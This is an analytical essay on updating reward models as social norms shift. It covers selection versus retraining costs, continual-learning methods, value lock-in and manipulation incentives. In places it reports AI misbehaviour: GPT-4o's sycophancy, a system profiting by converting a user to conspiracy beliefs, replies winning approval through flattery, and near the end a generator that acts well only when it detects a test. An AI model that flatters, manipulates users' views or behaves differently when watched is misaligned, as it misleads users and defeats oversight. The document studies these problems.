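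If the system has stored the drafts for last week's requests, the developer can also preview an update by scoring them again with the new reward model and listing every request for which the top-scoring draft changes. If nearly all of the changes concern forms of address, the update probably reflects the new votes. If many involve refusals, the developer has found a problem before the update reaches users.

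Balancing a new reward against safety is simpler too. Chittepu and colleagues use a second model that scores how harmful an output is, and select by

reward − λ × harm.

An update that stretches the reward scale upsets this balance, so the developer has to choose λ again. In the ideal distribution, average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the λ that meets a chosen limit. The search needs only representative prompts and a few scored drafts for each. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, best-of-N selection with this combined score balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that leave the generator frozen, and came close to methods that fine-tune it. For word-by-word guidance, the same λ is only approximate, because such methods don't sample exactly from the ideal distribution.

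If an update turns out badly, the developer can load the previous reward model, and the old behaviour returns with the next request. If the system uses a guide, the developer has to restore the old guide as well. A developer who trained the generator instead could also return to a saved copy, but would lose every other improvement from the same round of training.

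## When does the generator need training as well?

The generator should be trained as well if it lacks the knowledge the new judgements require, if it almost never produces outputs that score well under them, or if it handles so many requests that drawing extra drafts costs more than a round of training.

### Missing knowledge and rare outputs

If an image generator has never learned that feijoada contains black beans, an updated reward model can mark down every picture with peas, but choosing the highest-scoring picture will only return the one with the fewest peas. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because it raises the probability of outputs that the generator already produces. The generator needs the missing fact, either in the prompt or through training on material that contains it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, continued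 pretraining its coding model to improve the model's knowledge before using reinforcement learning. A developer can test whether training is necessary by putting the missing fact in the prompt. If the pictures then come out right, the prompt may be enough.

The Stockholm generator that writes *du* in 0.5% of its drafts would improve slowly at first under reinforcement learning. If training draws eight letters per prompt and reinforces the better ones, about 96% of those groups contain no letter with *du* to reinforce. Training the generator directly on some well-written letters that use *du* would raise the share before reinforcement learning begins. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT, in which fine-tuning on ideal responses is followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

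The result also depends on which version of the generator is the reference during training. One round at β = 0.35 only brings the share of *du* back to 20%. If the developer then uses the newly trained generator as the reference, a second round multiplies the odds by 52 again and brings the share to 93%. A third brings it above 99%, although the panel's support for *du* is still 80%. Repeated rounds can therefore make a rare output common, but a developer who keeps running them will exaggerate norms that have stopped changing.

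### When selection costs more than training

Suppose, with invented prices, that a draft costs €0.001, scoring it costs €0.0001, and a round of training with all its tests costs €20,000. A trained generator needs one draft and no scoring, so selecting among N drafts adds

extra cost per request = (N − 1) × €0.001 + N × €0.0001.

Dividing €20,000 by this amount gives the number of requests at which training becomes cheaper.

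| Drafts per request | Extra cost per request | Break-even number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | €0.0111 | 1.8 million |
| 16 | €0.0166 | 1.2 million |
| 485 | €0.5325 | 38,000 |

The generator needs 11 drafts for a 90% chance of producing *du* when coverage is good, and 485 when it is poor. Compared with writing a single draft, that is 10 extra drafts versus 484, so training becomes worthwhile about 48 times sooner when coverage is poor.

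Only requests that need the extra drafts count towards these totals. If one request in 1,000 concerns a letter to a director, and the system can recognise such requests, it reaches 38,000 of them after 38 million requests in total. A system that already generates 16 drafts for other reasons needs no extra drafts for the new norm.

The benefit of training also has to last long enough to recover its cost. With 100,000 affected requests a month, selecting among 16 drafts costs €1,660 a month, so training saves money only if the developer doesn't have to repeat it within a year. With a million requests a month, training pays for itself in about five weeks.

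### Methods for training a generator repeatedly

To avoid retraining on all old and new preferences each time, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, propose a method that needs only a sample of the old data. For each prompt, people have ranked several outputs, and the method computes a target share for each:

target share ∝ previous generator's probability × exp(advantage / β).

The advantage depends on the output's rank and stays between −1 and 1, which keeps the target shares from reaching 0% or 100%. Training moves the generator's shares towards these targets. The method also stores some old prompts with their earlier target shares. If the generator moves further from those earlier targets than it was at the start, training puts more weight on matching them.

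The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic scorers graded the final generator from 0 to 1 on each task.

| Method | Answers | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 |
| Direct preference optimisation with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 |
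| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 |
| Reinforcement learning on all old and new data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 |

COPR nearly matched full retraining. CPPO, an older method that keeps training a separate reward model alongside the generator, did worse here. But it did best on a second sequence, in which only the subject area changed and the task stayed the same. It averaged 0.890, compared with 0.877 for COPR and 0.879 for full retraining, though these differences are small relative to the reported variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CPPO's reward model performs poorly when the tasks are very different. A change in manners is probably more like a change of subject than a change of task, so the second result is mildly encouraging for incremental reward updates.

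Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, object that earlier tests used too few tasks. Their generator learned from six datasets in turn, covering instructions, general questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The method replays some old pairs and uses the loss

−(1 − p)² × log p,

where p is the probability that the generator's implied scores give to the preferred output. The factor (1 − p)² reduces the pressure on pairs that the generator already ranks correctly. After each dataset, the method removes small, presumably noisy components from the parameter update. It then halves the part of the update that lies along the directions of earlier updates, and adds the result to the model.

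With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an AI grader gave the final generator an average of 57.4 out of 100, compared with 49.1 for ordinary replay and 57.0 for training on all six datasets at once. Its scores on earlier datasets rose by an average of 1.3 points during later training, while replay's fell by 6.7. Its lead over replay in the final score was smaller with other models, at 3.5 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. Low forgetting isn't enough to recommend a method, since one alternative improved by 3.3 points on earlier datasets but learned so little that it finished at 34.0.

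### Would these methods let a norm reverse?

Neither paper reports a test in which a preference reverses. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when someone makes a risky request, but no answer that was right in one dataset becomes wrong in the next. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, argues that when the targets of alignment change, the main difficulty is conflict between preferences, not just forgetting.

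Judging by their formulas, both methods would resist a reversal. If COPR's stored prompts include letters from the years when people preferred titles, any move towards *du* on those letters counts as forgetting, and the weight on the old targets rises until training pushes the generator back. In LifeAlign, an update that exactly undoes an earlier one lies entirely along the earlier direction, so the method keeps only half of it. LifeAlign's loss also understates majorities. When votes split 80 to 20 for *du*, the loss is lowest when p is about 63%.

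The developer would have to remove outdated material from each method's memory, as with replay for a reward model. COPR stores separate prompts, so people can review them one by one. LifeAlign stores whole parameter updates, and one update may combine a reversed norm with hundreds that still hold.

### What repeated training damages

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters. GRPO and GSPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

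| Method | Each task just after training (%) | All tasks at the end (%) | Other benchmarks at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, as several earlier studies had reported, but training with GSPO still lowered scores by 14 points on previously learned tasks and by almost 9 on unrelated benchmarks. These are reasoning tasks, so the losses from a round of training on cultural norms could be much smaller.

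Developers often penalise the generator for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but they usually measure that movement on the prompts they are currently training on. In Stockholm, such a penalty would limit changes to letters and say little about refusals. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that uses the old prompts instead:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2).

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an output in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token between the old and new generators on text that the old one writes. With B = 1 and H = 200, the loss is at most 0.1 if D is 0.0001, but the bound guarantees nothing if D is 0.01. A developer who still has the old prompts can measure D, but having people judge some refusals is probably more informative.

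CPO needs no old data. It identifies the parameters that changed most in earlier rounds and penalises further changes to them. This cut the performance loss on learned tasks to about 2 points. But accuracy on RealworldQA, a test of spatial understanding, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, a drop that is not visible in the higher average. CPO might also hinder a reversal, since the parameters that changed most when the generator learned to use titles may be the ones that have to change back.

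Training the generator can also make its reward model less useful. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that as reinforcement learning proceeded, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different replies to the same prompt. In the Stockholm case, once nearly every draft uses *du*, the large score gap between *du* and the title no longer helps to rank the drafts. The reward model then has to judge finer points of tone, on which it may have few votes.

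Their remedy, MetaRM, reuses the original preference pairs. At each step, it temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the generator's new replies. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original pairs using the adjusted model, and applies that gradient to the unadjusted model. This gives more weight to original pairs that also help distinguish the new replies.

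The researchers alternated between this and training the generator. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the new replies to those from before reinforcement learning in 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% of cases over four rounds. The preference rate also peaked in the third round for harmlessness, and in the fourth for summaries. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so any one decline after a peak could be chance, but all three tests showed one.

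MetaRM encourages the reward model to give replies different scores, regardless of which reply people would prefer. It also can't teach a new norm, because it uses the old labels. After a substantial round of generator training, the developer should collect votes on the new drafts and include the cost of those votes in the break-even calculation.

### How often developers retrain

Developers have often retrained the reward model and the generator together. Anthropic described updating both roughly weekly in 2022, and Meta trained Llama 2 in successive rounds in 2023. They did this to keep the reward model accurate as the generator improved, rather than to follow social norms.

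More recent disclosures show very different intervals. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. Each update involved new post-training (training after pretraining). The updates focused on personality and helpfulness, which are at least closely related to manners.

OpenAI withdrew an update after three days because it made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests did not reveal the problem, and it had no specific test for excessive friendliness. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI relied on the positive test results. A new reward for *du* could cause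 a similar problem if it also made letters too familiar and nobody tested for that.

Cursor works much faster. It reports in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that turning user data into a tested new version of its coding model takes about five hours, so it can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is short, most of the training data come from the version being trained. Cursor says older data would make training harder and over-optimisation more likely.

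This shows that frequent generator training is technically possible, but changing norms give little reason for it. Even if support for *du* rose by two percentage points a month, it would rise by only about 0.01 points in five hours, which is too little for any panel to measure.

### Choosing an interval

A mixed schedule seems most reasonable for norms. The developer updates the reward model whenever new votes confirm a change, uses selection in the meantime, and trains the generator occasionally.

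The invented prices give a rough interval. Suppose the system handles a million requests a month, and each month changed norms come to affect another 2.4% of them. If the system draws 16 drafts for those requests, its monthly bill for selection rises by about €400 every month until the developer trains the generator. With training every T months,

average monthly cost ≈ €20,000 / T + €400 × T / 2.

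This is lowest, at €4,000, when T = √(2 × 20,000 / 400) = 10 months. Training every 5 or 20 months would cost €5,000, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. If new votes and repairs for forgetting doubled the price of a training round, the best interval would rise to only about 14 months.

The formula assumes that selection works well enough in the meantime. The developer can check this by measuring coverage again after each reward update. Training can wait if a dozen attempts are enough to get one good draft and few requests are affected, but if it takes hundreds of attempts, the generator needs training now, regardless of the schedule.

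How often the generator needs training also depends on how quickly judgements go out of date. A developer can measure that speed much as Keswani and colleagues did, by keeping old reward models and testing them all on the latest votes. If last year's model is nearly as accurate as last month's, the generator has little new to learn. The developer should also record how much each training round reduces accuracy on old tasks, because a large loss favours longer intervals between rounds even when computation is cheap.

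A direct test would use a year of real votes to update two copies of one system. Both copies would use the same updated reward models, but one copy's generator would train every quarter and the other's only at the end of the year. People from the group concerned would then judge both copies' outputs month by month, including outputs on a set of unrelated tasks.

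## Should the reward follow norms wherever they go?

The methods for updating a reward model assume that a confirmed change in people's judgements should change the scores. This is easy to accept for changes in forms of address, but harder if people have become crueller, if a campaign has cast a large share of the votes, or if the system itself helped to change people's minds.

### What a fixed reward does to a changing society

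An outdated reward model holds users to old manners, but society can move on without it. Value lock-in is more serious. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a state in which one set of ideas stays dominant while the alternatives fade or vanish. A fixed reward could contribute to this if people adjust to the system. If every letter that Swedes draft with an assistant uses titles, saying *du* takes more courage, and fewer people may try it.

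Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this process with equations and simulations. Each simulated person has an assistant. At every step, the person's values move towards those that suit current conditions, but also towards the assistant's record of what the person used to value. The assistant updates that record as a moving average:

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × the person's current values.

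A small λ means slow updating. If conditions change at a steady speed, a single person with an assistant ends up behind them by

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the researchers' default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. If λ is 0.01, the lag is 220 steps. If the assistant updates its record completely at every step, the lag is only 22.

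Social conditions can change more slowly if institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions follow opinion as fast as people learn from experience, then by the researchers' formula, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The default assistant lowers that fraction from one half to one third, and the assistant with λ = 0.01 lowers it to one twelfth.

Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record differs from their own values, but they keep using it if the record and their values are equally out of date. High satisfaction would therefore not show that a reward model is current.

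These results support frequent updating, but they don't show that every new norm deserves to be followed. In the model, well-being is closeness to the values that suit current conditions, so keeping up is good by definition. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for this definition and acknowledge that people may sometimes have a moral duty to resist social change. A reward model retrained every year on majority judgements in Germany in the 1930s would probably have learned to approve of excluding Jews from clubs and shops, and so would have done more harm than one left unchanged since 1928.

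### When a system gains by changing people

Following people's judgements creates a further problem if the system can influence those judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward according to a fixed rule. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind (preferences, beliefs and emotions). An action can change that state as well as the situation, and each state of mind has its own rule for scoring actions.

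In one example, a system can either show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one +100. Three in a row earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0. A system that adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them therefore does best by converting him, although he didn't want this at the start.

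The numbers alone don't show whether the influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same structure can describe influence that seems desirable, such as when a patient hates a physiotherapist's exercises at first but is later glad of them.

They compare eight ways of deciding which judgements should count:

| Objective | Judgements that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
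| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It entrenches those views and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have reached without the system | It gives up on improving on that course and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
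| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later effects | It limits what the system can do and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

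Even a fixed reward might give a system an incentive to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The system then keeps him writing because its reward counts only his original wish.

Carroll and colleagues argue that periodic retraining may not fix lock-in either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects new judgements, he will ask for more of the same, and the new reward will score the old system's influence on him as good.

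A frozen generator with best-of-N selection is less exposed to some of these problems, because it chooses one reply at a time and can't learn to give replies that people dislike at first but approve of later. But annotators judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can score well by persuading them that it is good. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, and they mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information as ways to win approval. A reward model trained on such judgements would bias selection in the same way.

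Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable and sometimes welcome, as in education. Their alternative is to let a system pursue its best estimate of someone's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values:

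total conflict over the interaction ≤ an agreed tolerance.

Another limit requires the person to endorse the whole interaction afterwards. That alone wouldn't protect Bob, who by then is happy to be a conspiracy theorist, so the proposal also limits manipulation and requires beliefs to be grounded in evidence. Someone would still have to measure these things and choose the tolerances. The hard choice therefore moves from the reward to the limits, and Kanwal and Tran describe their formal scheme as a starting point.

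### Evidence of a feedback loop

Influence on one person can become a loop when many people use the same system. Qiu, He and colleagues model users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each combines private observations with the AI system's estimate, which the system has built from the users' own reports. Nobody allows for this overlap, so people's own evidence returns to them looking like independent confirmation. If the system gives each of n users' reports a weight of λ₁, and users give its estimate a weight of λ₂, the group fails to reach the right answer whenever

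n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The researchers add that people tend to give each other's opinions less weight in larger groups, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

Norms have no true value to estimate, but reward updates can count the same votes twice in a similar way. Suppose two Swedish towns each have an assistant that always uses the form of address most local annotators prefer. In one town 60% prefer *du*, and in the other 40% do. Each year, local opinion becomes a weighted average of the previous year's opinion (nine-tenths) and the usage in the assistant's letters (one-tenth). After a year, support for *du* is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64% in the first town and 0.9 × 40 = 36% in the second. After ten years, it is 86% and 14%. The majorities grow even though the annotators vote honestly and each update is accurate. If each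 assistant instead used *du* in proportion to local support, this loop would leave support at 60% and 40%.

The evidence that chatbots already have such effects is mixed. Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the participants were language models, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, so people might behave differently.

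The researchers also studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. At each of the three model switches they could test, the trend turned downwards. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and can't rule out other causes. Less variety in what people discuss also doesn't mean they agree more about it.

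They suggest randomised experiments to find out. A developer updating a reward model could delay the new scores for a random group of users and later compare that group's votes with those of the other users. If the users who received more letters with *du* also came to like *du* more, the system itself would have caused some of the next apparent change in norms.

### Momentary approval: the GPT-4o episode

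A reward can also go wrong by following people's reactions too closely, even if no norm has changed. For example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The reward based on users' ratings was only one of several changes in the update, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery.

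A hypothetical example shows how a weaker main reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while a reward based on users' ratings scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it has 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, even though neither reward has changed its ranking. Thumbs-down ratings may still be useful for finding bad replies on other subjects.

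In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked a reply at that moment, but a norm also covers how people should treat others. A Stockholm director might enjoy being addressed by title in a letter and still think clerks shouldn't have to write that way.

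Continued use is also weak evidence of what people endorse. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American election in which people who had to give up Facebook reported greater well-being. To measure a norm, a developer should therefore ask both the recipient and others how an assistant ought to treat people in a given situation. Asking again later would help to separate considered views from passing reactions.

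OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test that enforced this standard. The episode is therefore not evidence against following norms that a developer has measured properly.

### Four ways to decide which changes count

The simplest policy is to follow current judgements. Nobody at the developer has to decide which norms are good, and outsiders can check the scores against the votes. Keswani and colleagues argue that people will trust an AI system less if it ignores legitimate changes in their moral views. They also think developers should sometimes ignore illegitimate changes, but vote shares can't show whether a change is legitimate. The policy therefore works best for manners, where a mistake does little harm and the developer can soon correct it.

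In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) think that merely following norms still reinforces the status quo. They want systems to learn how moral views have changed in the past and anticipate where they will go. To test this, they trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries, the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for people of the time. An alignment method receives preference labels one century at a time. One test measures how well the method follows current values, another measures how close it comes to later ones, and a third lets its outputs influence the simulated people.

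The anticipatory methods extrapolate the trend in the labels for each pair of answers. If support for *du* rose from 50% to 60% between two surveys, a straight-line forecast would train the system on a label of 70%. On the test of later values, the highest score was 31.7, from a method that trained on current labels using direct preference optimisation. Anticipatory methods with the same algorithm scored between 29.8 and 31.3. Anticipation helped with RLHF, where the best score rose from 23.3 to 29.5. An anticipatory method also came first by a small margin when the system could influence people.

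The researchers call these results exploratory. They used almost entirely English texts and found that the historical models reflect past trends in values only to a limited extent. The benchmark also treats closeness to later values as progress, so it would reward a correct forecast of moral decline. Short-term forecasts can fail too, as with New Zealand's blasphemous oath. Forecasts may be more useful for choosing which questions to ask next than for setting scores.

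A third policy lets the reward follow changing manners but fixes some limits, based on rights, law or a published constitution. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 37% of Republicans supported legal same-sex marriage. A reward model trained on a panel of Republicans might learn to prefer a reply that declines to help a gay couple plan their wedding. Under a fixed rule requiring equal service, the system would discard that reply before comparing scores.

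Limits also reflect the time in which they are written. A constitution that expressed majority opinion in 1550 would have made the punishment of witches permanent. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated values set centrally by a developer and found that these made different groups more alike, even when people had little influence on one another. A short list of limits would leave more room for local norms. The developer could revise the list through a slower process than a panel vote and publish the reasons for each change.

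The remaining policy is to let the affected groups decide through an explicit procedure. If the question is whether an assistant should say *du* to Swedish speakers in Finland, a panel of them could compare letters written under the old and new scores, discuss the evidence and vote. Discussion gives people a chance to consider reasons, which a quick rating doesn't. But it is slow and favours people who have time to attend, and a group can treat its own members badly. For example, a panel of older men could vote that assistants should address young women less politely.

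A developer could combine these policies by following the votes on manners, keeping firm limits on how the system treats people, and using a formal procedure when a new norm comes close to those limits or when groups disagree.

### Whose judgements count?

Pooled votes can hide the views of the people most affected. Suppose a minority makes up 7% of the population, and 90% of its members find a certain word for their group insulting. If 20% of everyone else agrees, only about 25% of a representative sample will object, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes will treat the word as acceptable. A jury of personal reward models, as in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, would record the disagreement, but the majority could still outvote the minority.

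When a word refers to a group, the developer could count that group's votes separately and require its agreement. This wouldn't justify giving every group a veto over every subject, because people have a stronger claim to decide how an assistant speaks to or about them than how it serves others. On that view, Swedish speakers in Finland could reject *du* for themselves but not for people in Sweden, and people who disapprove of same-sex marriage could not decide what help gay couples receive.

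Someone has to decide who belongs to the group whose norms the reward follows, and members of different ages, sexes or classes may disagree. If they do, it may be fairer to state the setting or the user's own preference in the prompt than to use one score for the whole group.

### How a campaign could capture an update

Any procedure that turns votes into scores gives people a reason to manipulate the votes. If the system returns the highest-scoring draft, a campaign only has to push a closely contested norm past 50% to change what every user receives. Methods that respond faster to real change are easier to manipulate in this way. Suppose a developer collects 100 votes a month through open rating buttons, and 48% favour *du*. With a 12-month window, 49 extra votes for *du* in the final month would reverse the result. If the developer instead discounts votes by a factor of γ = 0.5 per month,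 the whole history has the weight of 200 new votes, and 9 extra votes would be enough.

Rare topics are especially vulnerable to voting campaigns because they attract few honest votes. Training that concentrates on disagreements with the old model would increase this vulnerability, since it would select exactly the votes that a campaign had supplied to overturn an existing norm.

Inviting a random sample is safer than accepting votes from anyone. The developer can limit how much each person contributes, compare open ratings with the invited panel's votes, and confirm important changes with a second panel at an unannounced time. These safeguards shouldn't stop people from campaigning to change minds. Swedish reformers spent more than a century trying to improve the reputation of *ni*, and a developer should count the votes of anyone they persuaded. The developer should reject votes from invented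 people or from people paid to misreport their views.

The developer could also steer the process toward its own interests, since it chooses the questions, the panel and the date of each update. It might wait until users have grown used to sponsored recommendations before asking whether assistants may make them. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. An outside auditor would need to see the questions the developer considered and dropped, as well as the votes it used.

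### Disclosure and appeal

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It later acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information and promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

A useful notice of a norm update would list the judgements that changed, with the old and new vote shares, the dates, the number of annotators, and how the developer recruited them. It would also name who approved the change and show some outputs from before and after. Publishing the whole anchor set would help a campaign target it, so the developer could release part of it and give auditors the rest.

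People can contest an update only if they can see what it changed. Someone in Finland who finds the new letters too familiar needs a place to object and a reviewer who didn't approve the update. The reviewer should be able to order a new vote among the people concerned and restore the old scores for that setting until the vote is done. OpenAI's planned improvements include an optional test phase in which volunteers can give feedback before a release, but no way to contest a release afterwards.

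Bad updates also need a quick remedy because they affect every user at once. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. With a frozen generator, reloading the old reward model could be even quicker, but someone must first notice the problem and have the authority to act.

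### Problems that a reward update cannot reach

A reward model scores a generator's text without detecting the aim behind it. Suppose a generator has learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test and to pursue another aim otherwise. Its drafts for annotators would be courteous, and the updated reward model could rank them all correctly without revealing the hidden aim. If the generator writes code with a flaw that no annotator can spot, the annotators' votes will train the reward model to score that code highly. To find such problems, a developer has to examine the generator itself and test it in situations that it can't easily recognise as tests.

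Updating the reward also leaves the generator's abilities unchanged. If the generator can plan a cyberattack, the reward model may rank a refusal above the plan, but anyone who obtains the generator without the selection step can still get the plan. OpenAI separately checks whether its most advanced models could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such checks should cover repeated attempts as well as single replies, because selection can make a rare ability more useful. A generator that produces working attack code in 5% of drafts has a 56% chance of producing at least one working version in 16 drafts.
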